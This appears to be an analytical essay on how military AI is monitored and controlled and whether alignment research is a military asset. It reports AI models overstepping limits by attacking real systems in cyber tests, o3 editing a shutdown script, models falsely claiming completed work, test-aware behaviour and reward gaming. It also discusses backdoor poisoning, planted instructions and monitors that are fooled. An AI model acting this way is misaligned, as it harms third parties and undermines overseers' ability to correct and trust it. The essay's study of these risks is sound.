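If engineers cannot prove that a network handles every image correctly, they can at least watch for images unlike the ones it learned from. The Vanderbilt team based its monitors largely on a statistical method called conformal prediction. The engineers set aside *n* ordinary examples and give each a score for how strange it looks beside the training data. In operation, the monitor scores each new input in the same way and counts how many of the reserved examples, *k*, are at least as strange. It then calculates

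*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1).

Suppose a team reserves 999 images, and only four of them are at least as strange as what the camera now sees. Then *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and a monitor with a 1% threshold raises an alarm. The method is appealing because it guarantees a limit on false alarms. If new images come from the same source as the reserved ones, no more than 1% of them will set off the alarm, however the network inside is designed.

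At a 1% false alarm rate, a camera that takes 20 images a second would give a false alarm every five seconds on average, so a practical monitor has to combine evidence from several images before it acts. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed problems. A network can misread an ordinary image, and an enemy can hide a rocket launcher inside a delivery van that looks familiar. This kind of monitor is better at detecting smoke, darkness or a damaged lens.

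### When the monitor has to take over

Run-time assurance does not require proof that the learned controller is safe. It combines the complex primary controller and the trusted monitor with a simple backup controller that can always bring the machine back to safety. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can replace or retrain the primary controller without repeating the safety proof, because the monitor doesn't depend on how that controller works.

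Suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres per second straight towards a boundary it must not cross, and it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the boundary at that speed, it has not yet broken the rule, but no controller can keep it from crossing. The monitor must therefore keep the drone within a smaller set of states than the rule allows, namely those from which it can still stop in time.

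Real monitors must also allow for delay and error. If the system takes half a second to detect the danger and apply the brakes, the drone covers another 10 metres at full speed, so the backup has to take over at 50 metres. If the drone's position estimate could be wrong by up to 15 metres, the takeover point moves out to 65 metres. In general, the distance is *v*²/(2*a*) + *vt* + *e*, where *t* is the delay and *e* is the largest position error.

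| Situation | Braking distance | Delay | Position error | Takeover point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, ideal conditions | 40 m | 0 m | 0 m | 40 m |
| Half-second delay | 40 m | 10 m | 0 m | 50 m |
| Delay and 15 m position error | 40 m | 10 m | 15 m | 65 m |
| The same, but brakes give only 4 m/s² | 50 m | 10 m | 15 m | 75 m |
| The same as the third row, but at 40 m/s | 160 m | 20 m | 15 m | 195 m |

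The monitor's guarantee depends on the accuracy of these numbers. Suppose an enemy interferes with satellite navigation, so that the drone believes it is 30 metres farther from the boundary than it really is. The monitor takes over when the measured distance reaches 65 metres, but the true distance is then 35 metres. The drone needs 50 metres to react and stop, so it crosses the boundary by 15 metres, even though every component worked as its designers intended. Hobbs and colleagues note that safety guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system departs far enough from it.

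Wider safety margins also reduce usable space. In a square zone 500 metres across, a drone that needs a 65-metre margin on every side can fly at 20 metres per second in any direction in about 55% of the area, compared with about 71% for a 40-metre margin. Better sensors and quicker monitors would let a commander use more of the same airspace without more risk, which is a modest example of control adding to a weapon's usable power.

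An aeroplane that stops in mid-air falls, so its fallback might be to fly in a circle until somebody decides what to do next. For a weapon, the harder question is whether any safe fallback exists. Turning away from a boundary is usually harmless, but a ship may be lost if its defensive gun stops firing during an attack.

### Assurance cases and the first demonstrations

The fourth tool, the assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Its top claim might be that an aircraft will stay on the taxiway. That claim rests on smaller claims about the camera, the network, the brakes and the monitor, each supported by evidence. Traditionally, engineers finish the argument before the system enters service.

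The programme's researchers wanted to recalculate parts of it during operation. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes measures of confidence in particular safety properties, which the system computes as it runs, and reports applying them to an aviation platform with an image-processing network. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) develops the idea for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. If glare makes the network's estimates less certain, confidence in the claim about staying on the taxiway falls, and the aircraft can slow down or stop. (The weakness is that somebody has to choose the probability model behind the confidence figure, and that model can be wrong too.)

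DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes demonstrations of these tools in the air, on land and at sea after the programme's first 18 months. In the air demonstration, Boeing's small test aircraft taxied rather than flew. Its assurance software detected an obstacle on the runway and routed the aircraft around it. When the researchers added noise to the camera feed or obscured it, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. In a related test, the Collins team simulated a defect in the learned component, and the run-time monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

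On land, HRL Laboratories tested its tools on the Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle. A learned component sorted laser measurements into "ground" and "not ground" so the vehicle could steer around obstacles. A monitor measured how far the vehicle's behaviour departed from a mathematical model with computer-checked safety proofs. At sea, Northrop Grumman worked with Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania on an underwater vehicle that inspected equipment on the seabed without a map. According to DARPA, the vehicle needed much less time and energy than before, and did in one mission what would normally take several.

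DARPA's account of the demonstrations gives no failure rates or numbers of trials, so it shows that the tools can work together on real vehicles but not how often they fail. The programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said at the time that important work remained before anyone could deploy the tools. By 2023, Collins had moved on to flight tests with two aircraft, using a learned collision avoider, a conventional backup planner and a monitor that chose between the two systems' plans. The tests included a deliberately defective network and a moving storm.

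DARPA also planned from the start to release the programme's tools publicly, for both commercial and military use. So, at least in 2017, the agency funding this work was not trying to keep it from rivals.

### The ground-collision system and the X-62A

The best evidence that run-time assurance works comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has no learned parts. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

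Auto GCAS has the same structure as the drone's monitor. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the same figures. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had caused three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. DefenceTalk reports 34 such accidents and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004. Nobody has run a controlled comparison, but the system acts only at the last instant, so most of the aircraft it is credited with saving would probably have crashed without it.

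The system's designers worked hard to make pilots accept it. It waits until after a human pilot would have reacted, because interrupting low flying unnecessarily would disrupt missions, and pilots can override it. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force and NASA spent almost three decades researching the system, even though its rule is simply to avoid hitting the ground and nobody had to train or verify a neural network.

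The X-62A, a modified F-16, is the stronger test of learned controllers. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, AI agents first fought simulated dogfights and beat human pilots five times out of five. Defense News (2024) reports that those agents had not yet learned to follow safety guidelines, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. The team had to encode safety rules before AI could fly the real aircraft. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

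AI first flew the aircraft in December 2022. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 such flights before the aircraft flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Who won the dogfights is classified. Safety pilots aboard could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The base adds that the Air Force had historically prohibited machine learning in this role because of the high risk. In a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024), officials say the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

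These flights changed what the Air Force was willing to try, which supports the view that control makes autonomy usable. The evidence on safety is weaker because there were few flights, and trained pilots were ready to take over on every one. The AI also didn't have to choose targets, because everybody knew which aircraft was the opponent.

A later experiment on the same jet tested run-time assurance directly, with a human pilot in place of the AI. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, in which the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. Their system blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level U-turn:

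command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot + *λ* × backup.

When the aircraft is far from a limit, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot notices nothing. As the safety margin shrinks, *λ* rises smoothly to 1 and the backup takes full control. This gradual handover is gentler than a sudden switch and lets the pilot fly along the edge of the permitted area.

The system passed all 14 tests, although the measured acceleration briefly exceeded the limit of 4 g (four times the force of gravity) by a fraction of a g. In the mathematical model, capping the command at 4 g guarantees that the aircraft stays within the limit, but the real controls respond with a lag that the model did not fully capture. The excess was harmless here, and engineers could allow for it with a slightly lower cap. Fourteen successes alone would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in five, so confidence in the system has to come mainly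 from the proof and from how well the model fits the aircraft.

### What SABER and ASIMOV have found so far

DARPA's later programmes deal with two problems that Assured Autonomy mostly left open: an intelligent enemy and ethical judgement. (A third, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, continues the engineering more directly by combining learned components with explicit rules.)

DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme is building a team of friendly attackers to test military AI in the field. Researchers already know how to corrupt a model's training data, steal a model, or print a patch that causes a camera system to misidentify an object. But they have usually shown this under controlled conditions, and DARPA concludes that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The programme manager, Nathaniel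 Bastian, said there is no well-developed way to check AI systems already in the field for such weaknesses. The Pentagon's own directive nevertheless requires AI in weapons to withstand deception.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists the test vehicles as an off-road ground vehicle with cameras and laser sensors and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The attackers will get more information about their targets in some tests than in others, which could eventually show how much protection a military gains by keeping the design of its AI secret. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes four months of planning followed by four exercises over nine months.

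No results from SABER appear to be public as of early December 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May, so some of the work will run into 2028. DARPA might classify the most useful findings, since a list of attacks that work on American vehicles would also help an enemy.

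The other programme is Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV). DARPA's *ASIMOV* describes two planned benchmarks, one for how ethically difficult a proposed use of autonomy is and the other for how ready a system is to perform in it. The distinction is sensible, because a system might be ready to clear mines from an empty sea lane but not to guard a checkpoint. DARPA invited proposals in January 2024, and DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, each for a different approach. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) reports that one went to Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales. DARPA paid for seven approaches at once, which suggests that it did not know how to measure ethical difficulty or readiness. ASIMOV does not appear to have published any benchmark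 scores for an actual weapon either.

### Why "lawful target" is not a formula

The successes so far have all involved rules that a computer can check against measured numbers, such as "at least 500 feet apart", "above 18,700 feet" and "inside this boundary". A monitor can calculate how close the machine is to breaking such a rule and what it would take to avoid doing so.

Under the laws of war, whether a target is lawful depends on what a person or object is doing, how sure the attacker is, how many civilians are nearby and how important the attack is. A truck may be a lawful target while it carries rockets and an unlawful one an hour later when it carries refugees, though it may look the same from above both times. Even if a sensor could count every civilian nearby, the law gives no number of expected civilian deaths above which an attack becomes excessive.

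Engineers can still formalise substitutes, such as the time limits and boundaries described earlier, or a ban on striking within 300 metres of any hospital on a list. These rules could prevent many unlawful attacks, and a monitor can enforce them even if the learned part of the weapon has the wrong goal. In the drone case, a prohibited zone around the market would have saved the people in it. But such zones protect only the places that someone has listed. A monitor checking coordinates against the same mislabelled data would have allowed the strike on the girls' school in Iran.

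Armed forces can get much of the control they need from ordinary control engineering, which draws little on alignment research. A geofence monitor, for example, makes a drone more controllable without changing the objective of the drone's network. The remaining need concerns judgement and context, which the proofs do not cover.

### Language-model agents

An agent based on a language model carries out tasks by using software tools to send messages, move money or edit files. Armed forces want such agents for planning and intelligence work, and run-time assurance techniques partly apply to them. A gate between the agent and its tools can inspect each proposed action and block it.

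Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out what such a gate can guarantee, using the example of an assistant with three rules. The assistant must not transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day, send anything after the user withdraws permission, or email private personal information to an unapproved recipient. The gate can enforce the first two rules exactly, because it only has to keep a running total and record whether permission still stands. The privacy rule depends on what the email means, so the gate has to rely on a fallible judge, usually another model. With the same information, that judge can miss fewer violations only by blocking more acceptable emails.

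There is a close military parallel in a planning agent. A gate could guarantee that the agent never issues an order without a valid authorisation code or assigns more missiles than it has, but not that it never proposes an unlawful target. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 targets, of which 10 are unlawful, and a judge misses 10% of the unlawful ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. The judge would let through one unlawful target and block about 50 lawful ones. A commander under pressure might be tempted to make the judge less strict. Ray also shows that the judge's error rate in testing may not hold once an adversary disguises what the judge sees.

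Blocking unsafe actions can also leave an agent unable to do its job. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls this the "verifier tax". In an experiment with agents that handle transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. That finding comes from a single study, and the review gives most of the field's main claims its lowest certainty rating.

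In newer work, enforcing the rules reduces agents' performance less. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) have the agent write out a structured plan and verify it against the rules before using any tool. If the gate later blocks an action, the verified plan gives the agent a permitted way to continue. Across several benchmarks, their agents broke none of the written rules and completed 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternatives. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) also reports perfect benchmark compliance with rules about the order of actions, such as checking a user's identity before opening a file. *Tether* (2026) monitors what an agent's programs do to the computer. It can stop an agent from using the network at any point after it has read a secret file, which would be valuable to any intelligence agency.

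A verifier enforces the rules as written, even if they are wrong. Dantas and colleagues found that, on one benchmark, language models translated ordinary instructions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time. People can write the rules by hand, which is practical for a few dozen permissions but hardly for everything a commander would want a subordinate to understand.

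The effects of an agent's actions are also harder to predict than the motion of the drone in the earlier example. A monitor can calculate where a braking drone will stop, but no comparable equation predicts what happens after an agent sends a general a misleading intelligence summary. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) makes a similar point about safety filters for learned controllers, which depend on predicting how the environment responds to each action. A gate can restrict who receives the summary, but whether the summary is fair depends on the model that wrote it, and developers currently shape that model's behavior mostly through training.

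## The case that alignment research is a military asset

Shaping a model's behaviour through training is a central concern of alignment research. Some people want governments to fund that research as a source of national power, while others warn that it will strengthen whoever already holds power. Both groups accept the argument's second premise, that alignment research produces the control armed forces need, but they disagree about whether this is good.

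### Advocates of public funding

Judd Rosenblatt argued in the Wall Street Journal that the nation that learns to keep AI aligned will have AI that fights for its interests with "mechanical precision" (*AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*, 2025). Rosenblatt is chief executive of AE Studio, a US company that builds AI products and does alignment research.

The essay's main evidence is commercial. Early language models had learned only to continue text, so a request for a recipe might produce something useless. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, taught them to follow instructions. OpenAI used it to turn an existing model into ChatGPT in 2022. Rosenblatt credits the method with trillions of dollars in value. That figure is rough, but the example supports the idea that control makes a capability usable, since the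 underlying model was the same. It gives less support to the claim that whoever makes the next breakthrough will dominate, because OpenAI published its method and rivals in several countries, including China, adopted it.

Rosenblatt's evidence about China is also weak. The essay describes an $8.2 billion Chinese fund as dedicated to AI control research. Six months later, *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* (Rosenblatt and Berg, 2025) called a fund of the same size and date the National AI Industry Investment Fund. An industrial investment fund might pay for some control research, but its size doesn't show how much China spends on that research.

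In the later essay, Rosenblatt and Berg called for "military-grade" alignment. They proposed that the government directly fund neglected alignment research, that major Pentagon AI contracts reserve computing power for work such as interpretability and reliable shutdown, and that federal land host AI research zones with alignment requirements. AE Studio could profit from such spending, which is a reason to check its chief executive's claims, though not to dismiss them.

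The US government had already accepted part of this case. In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which recommended a DARPA-led programme on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". The reason, Breaking Defense reported, was that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

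DARPA published the resulting programme's research agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), in June. It sets out 15 research challenges, drawing on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 Pentagon and intelligence agencies. The National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI, are partners. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is close to the definition of instruction-following.

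DARPA also wants researchers to prevent goal misgeneralisation, a standard problem in alignment research. It occurs when a model learns the wrong goal from examples that also fit the right one. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes a game-playing agent trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right. The drone that learned only to reach the truck would have the same fault.

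The sums are small so far. According to Granted AI (2026), a website for grant seekers, AI Forge plans several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million each. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports £27 million for a civilian alignment fund whose backers include OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI Safety Institute. The Pentagon's contracts with leading AI companies are worth up to $200 million each, more than 60 times the largest AI Forge award.

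### Critics who fear who will hold the controls

The most general warning is that controllable AI could strengthen dictatorships. Even harsh rulers have depended on officials and soldiers who might disobey, withhold information or fail to coordinate. AI that does exactly what its owner wants could remove these limits on a ruler's power. Some critics therefore suggest that safety researchers should consider keeping their advances private, as many people already think capabilities researchers should.

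Other safety researchers reply that without better control, AI itself may end up with the power, which would be little better. They also point out that the danger depends on the type of research. A method for making a model obey its owner more closely would help a dictator more than would a method for detecting whether someone has secretly trained the model to serve a dictator.

Ball and Hackemann provide the best evidence that alignment methods work for whoever holds the model. They describe three stages at which an owner can shape what a model says. Before training, the owner can filter the data. The owner can then train the model on people's preferences and on written guidelines. Once the model is in use, the owner can add hidden instructions and filters that block certain answers.

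China has used all three. Its internet regulator reportedly requires companies to test models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions, and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In the US, Elon Musk's changes to the hidden instructions of the chatbot Grok moved its answers towards his politics. Some of the changes also led it to praise Hitler, so a simple intervention can have effects that the chatbot's owner did not intend.

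A censor's needs are easier to meet than a commander's, because a censor mainly needs a model to refuse certain subjects and can tolerate many unnecessary refusals, while a commander needs it to act well in situations that nobody listed beforehand. China's censorship therefore shows that a state will specify and enforce alignment to its own ends, but it is weaker evidence about whether the methods would improve a weapon. Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, partly because they think more autonomous AI will need it even more.

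### Four attacks on the wrong systems

Recent accidents give armed forces a practical reason to pay for alignment. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave a model a fictional scenario and a target from which to retrieve hidden text. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online.

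Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It correctly identified the company as real, but assumed the exercise covered it and attacked. An internal research model broke into outside accounts after concluding that it was inside a copy of the internet, but stopped when it discovered its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading malicious software to a public code library, from which 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real.

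Anthropic identified the two faults as biased reasoning (interpreting evidence to justify carrying on) and recklessness. It found no sign that the models pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did. A military would recognise the problem of a subordinate so eager to complete the mission that he attacks the wrong people. A wartime cyber unit that made the same mistake as Opus 4.7 might disable a hospital or bring a neutral country into the war.

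Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But a military cyber unit would give that instruction, and would probably also remove the filters that block attacks in Anthropic's products, as the testers did.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even at 30%, the chance of completing ten such operations without a serious violation would be 0.7^10, or about 3%. The test was designed to tempt the models, so real rates could be much lower. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, which is some evidence that the research can fix the fault a military would care about.

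### Training on preferences and resisting planted orders

Most alignment research concerns language models, while many weapons use small networks that process images or measurements. How well an alignment method carries over to a weapon therefore depends on the method and on the kind of model the weapon uses.

| Method | Language-model agent for planning, intelligence or cyber work | Small drone with a learned vision network |
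|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Useful: officers can rank its plans and summaries | Slight: labelled images usually teach it more |
| Resistance to planted instructions | Essential: it reads text that the enemy wrote | Indirect: decoys and printed patches pose a similar threat |
| Interpretability | Useful but immature | Useful for investigating errors |
| Honesty and calibration | Both matter | Only calibration matters |
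| Supervision of many agents | Useful | Partial: a monitor can often rely on position and speed |
| Corrigibility | Increasingly important | Slight: the drone has no learned reason to resist an abort |

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. In the usual version, if the reward model gives answers A and B scores of *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

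1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 0, the chance that a person prefers A is about 88%. Further training then adjusts the main model to produce answers with higher scores. A military could have experienced officers compare draft plans, so that a planning agent learns things the officers would never think to write down.

But the officers would judge the plan before anyone had tried it, so the agent might learn to write plans that merely look good. CNAS describes a robot arm that trained on human feedback to grasp objects. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people watching. CNAS also notes that training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless may not suit operations that require secrecy, deception and force.

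In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, according to CNAS, researchers gave standard safety training to models that had learned to cheat on their tasks. The models then looked aligned on prompts like those in the safety training but stayed misaligned on other tasks. Wars produce many situations unlike the training examples, so passing familiar tests would be weak evidence that a model would behave well in one. Vaiana, a researcher at AE Studio, describes a possible remedy. Engineers channel the effects of detected cheating into a separate part of a small model and delete that part after training, though undetected cheating would presumably remain.

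Resistance to planted instructions matters more to armies than to most companies. A language model receives its orders and its reading material as text, so an enemy can hide an order in a document. Developers train models to obey their principal and to treat instructions from elsewhere as mere information. An AI agent that reads captured files and intercepted messages for military intelligence would need this protection constantly.

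An enemy can also plant instructions in training data, creating a backdoor that changes the model's behaviour when a particular signal appears. DARPA warns that a small, constant number of manipulated files can be enough. If 500 files were enough for any model, using more data would offer no protection, because the enemy would have to corrupt 0.05% of a million-file collection but only 0.00005% of a billion-file one.

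But a military agent cannot ignore everything the enemy writes, since it has to notice an offer of surrender or a sign marking a hospital. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. That is the right response when a test has gone wrong, but in war an enemy could plant the same clues around a lawful target. The agent can use codes to check whether an order came from headquarters, but not whether a notice on an enemy network is true.

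### Looking inside a model and trusting its reports

Interpretability researchers try to find the internal patterns that produce a network's behaviour. They look for activity that accompanies a concept, then strengthen or suppress it to see whether the behaviour changes. A military could use these methods to look for backdoors before deployment or to investigate an accident afterwards.

They could also reveal whether a system behaves better in tests than in the field. CNAS reports that in some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that somebody might be testing it, up from less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. A weapons tester would want to know this, because good behaviour on a test range might depend partly on the system recognising that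 it is being tested.

Methods for inspecting a model's internals are still too imprecise to settle most urgent questions. After the 2026 cyber incidents, Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5 for signs that it had not really treated its surroundings as simulated. The evidence only weakly suggested a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state. Detailed inspection also requires access to the internals, which a supplier may not want to share. A tool for finding hidden faults would also help an enemy who had stolen a copy of the model.

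Honesty and calibration would make a model's reports more useful. An honest model doesn't assert things that its reasoning contradicts, and a calibrated one is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Suppose a commander sets an identification system to report only vehicles that it classifies as hostile with 95% confidence. About 50 of every 1,000 reports will be wrong if the system is well calibrated, but 200 will be wrong if it is right only 80% of the time. The commander won't know that the error rate is four times what they intended to accept.

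Trainers can encourage calibration by penalising a forecast *p* with its squared distance from what happened, counting a correct identification as 1 and an error as 0. If the true chance of being correct is *q*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

The average penalty is lowest when *p* = *q*. With *q* = 0.8, reporting 80% gives an average penalty of 0.16, while reporting certainty gives 0.20, so exaggerating confidence increases the penalty. The DARPA challenges include building models that detect when a task is beyond their abilities and request guidance when the stakes are high.

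But calibration depends on conditions staying similar. If the enemy changes its camouflage, identifications made with 95% confidence may be right only 70% of the time. Honesty is a different problem, because armed forces want AI to be truthful towards their own side and sometimes to deceive the enemy. CNAS warns that authorised deception must not spread into unauthorised settings. Current models are not fully honest even when no one asks them to deceive. In 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use and found some in which it fabricated citations or claimed to have done things it had not, contradicting its own written reasoning. If a logistics agent falsely reported sending ammunition, its side could lose a battle.

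### Supervising many agents and calling them back

One person cannot read everything that a thousand agents do, so developers supervise them in layers. A quick filter passes suspicious activity to a capable model, which passes the worst cases to people. DARPA suggests a similar arrangement for approvals, where only high-stakes actions wait for a decision and the rest go ahead and are checked later. This would let a small staff direct many agents without approving each message.

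The search that followed the cyber incidents shows the scale layered review can reach. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity, and the first filter selected 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for Claude to examine. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. An earlier search of about 141,000 records missed a group of tests with internet access. As a result, Anthropic didn't discover an incident from January 2026 until August, which is much too slow for an army that needs to stop an attack in progress.

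Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour in tests. But a separate monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A military supervisor could fail in the same way if it accepted a planning agent's assurance that a building was empty. It would need independent evidence, such as a recent photograph. An enemy might also take over one agent and use it to mislead the rest, a threat DARPA wants researchers to tackle.

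Corrigibility matters most once an agent has left its owner's machines. Operators may be unable to physically shut off a cyber agent on an enemy network, and they lose most of their control over it if it copies itself elsewhere. Developers can train agents to accept shutdown and then test whether they do.

Rosenblatt reports one such test from 2025, in which the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 model a script that would shut it down. In 79 of 100 trials, the model edited the script so that it no longer worked. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still disobeyed 7% of the time. The lower figure is more relevant to a military, because without that instruction the model might have treated finishing its task as more important. If each of 100 agents had a 7% chance of ignoring a recall, about seven would keep running, which a commander trying to honour a ceasefire might find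 unacceptable. The experiment used a simple script on the tester's own computer, so the rate for a real recall could be higher or lower.

### In the Moment

The Pentagon has been funding research under the name "alignment" since before ChatGPT appeared. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022) asked for proposals on algorithms that could take over difficult decisions without human supervision, beginning with battlefield triage, which means sorting casualties when there are too few medics to treat everyone. Skilled medics often disagree about these cases, so software can't be tested against a set of agreed answers. DARPA therefore proposed measuring how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of people the military already trusts.

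Researchers first give a small group of experts a series of dilemmas and estimate traits such as willingness to take risks. They then give the algorithm the same dilemmas and calculate an alignment score, from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match. The first phase aimed to match the algorithm to a group of experts, and the second to one person, such as the surgeon in charge of a field hospital. DARPA argued that the military could not use fixed objectives, as a maker of self-driving cars might, because rules of engagement and a commander's intent can change quickly.

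Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains how one contractor built such a system. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses a trait, and a simple formula picks the option closest to the target. Suppose the trait is how much a patient's blame for the situation should count, on a scale from 0 to 1. If treating a wounded thief first rates 0.2 and treating the person who tried to stop him first rates 0.9, a target of 0.8 selects the second option and a target of 0.1 selects the first. *ALIGN* (2025) describes almost the same case. With no target, its model chose to treat the thief first because his injuries were worse. With a target that gave high weight to moral desert, it chose to treat the other person first.

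In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 participants, most of them combat medics. Participants saw decisions by several algorithms and rated how much they trusted each algorithm. The algorithms matched them to different degrees on traits that included concern for personal safety, preference for searching for more casualties or staying with current patients, and tendency to favour patients from their own unit.

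Trust rose with alignment, but the correlation was only about 0.22, which when squared suggests that alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The result for delegation was stronger. When participants had to choose between an aligned algorithm and the unaligned baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, which matches the target Kitware gives for the second phase. They could not choose to make the decision themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that medics would let an algorithm decide for them.

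The experiment also didn't measure whether the aligned decisions were better. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. An algorithm that favours its user's own unit could win that user's trust and still break this rule. DARPA included this favouritism as a trait because people differ on it, not because it recommends it. A system that can match anyone's priorities can also match bad ones, which is the danger Ball and Hackemann describe.

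In the Moment is good evidence for premise 2, because its purpose is to make people willing to delegate decisions they would otherwise make themselves. It offers less support for the case for secrecy, because British medics took part in trials in October 2025 and Kitware has publicly released its decision-making software. Kitware and its university partners have also produced about 60 publications. Triage is not a weapon, but the second phase extends the work to cyber defence, and little in the method is specific to medicine.

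### AICRAFT and the argument over its money

In early 2026 AE Studio advertised AICRAFT, a DARPA-funded project aimed at alignment researchers. It offered six researchers an engineering team for two weeks each to test a risky idea. Each researcher would contribute about four hours and receive $1,000, and the most promising project might get three more months. Vaiana also describes a government-funded AE Studio programme with the same format, built around six open questions.

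One reader objected that armed forces are the worst possible owners of powerful AI, and that aligning AI with them would only help them build more dangerous systems. The reader cited recent US military action in Iran and Venezuela, and thought that AI needs firm moral principles as well as alignment.

The project's defenders replied that the money was for basic science, like National Science Foundation grants. This describes the stage of the research rather than its eventual use, and AE Studio had promoted the project by citing the military's need for reliable AI. The defenders also argued that the Pentagon will build AI anyway, and that its systems will be less well aligned if alignment researchers refuse to help.

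With this second reply, both sides accept that the research will improve military systems, but they still disagree about whether the improvement reduces harm overall. If better alignment halves accidents per mission but persuades commanders to fly three times as many missions, accidents rise by half. Deliberate harm, the objector's main concern, would also rise if the missions were unjust. But if the Pentagon would fly the same missions with worse systems, refusing to help would lead to more deaths. The argument therefore depends partly on whether poor control really limits how much armies use these systems.

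Another researcher asked who would own the results and what it would take to publish them. Those terms would determine whether the work became available to everyone, as RLHF did, or gave one country an advantage.

### Whether control differs from other useful software

Almost any improvement in software helps armies. Faster databases help them track ammunition, and better compilers help them program missiles, but hardly anyone calls database research weapons engineering. If alignment research is a weapons asset only in this sense, then calling it one is true but unimportant.

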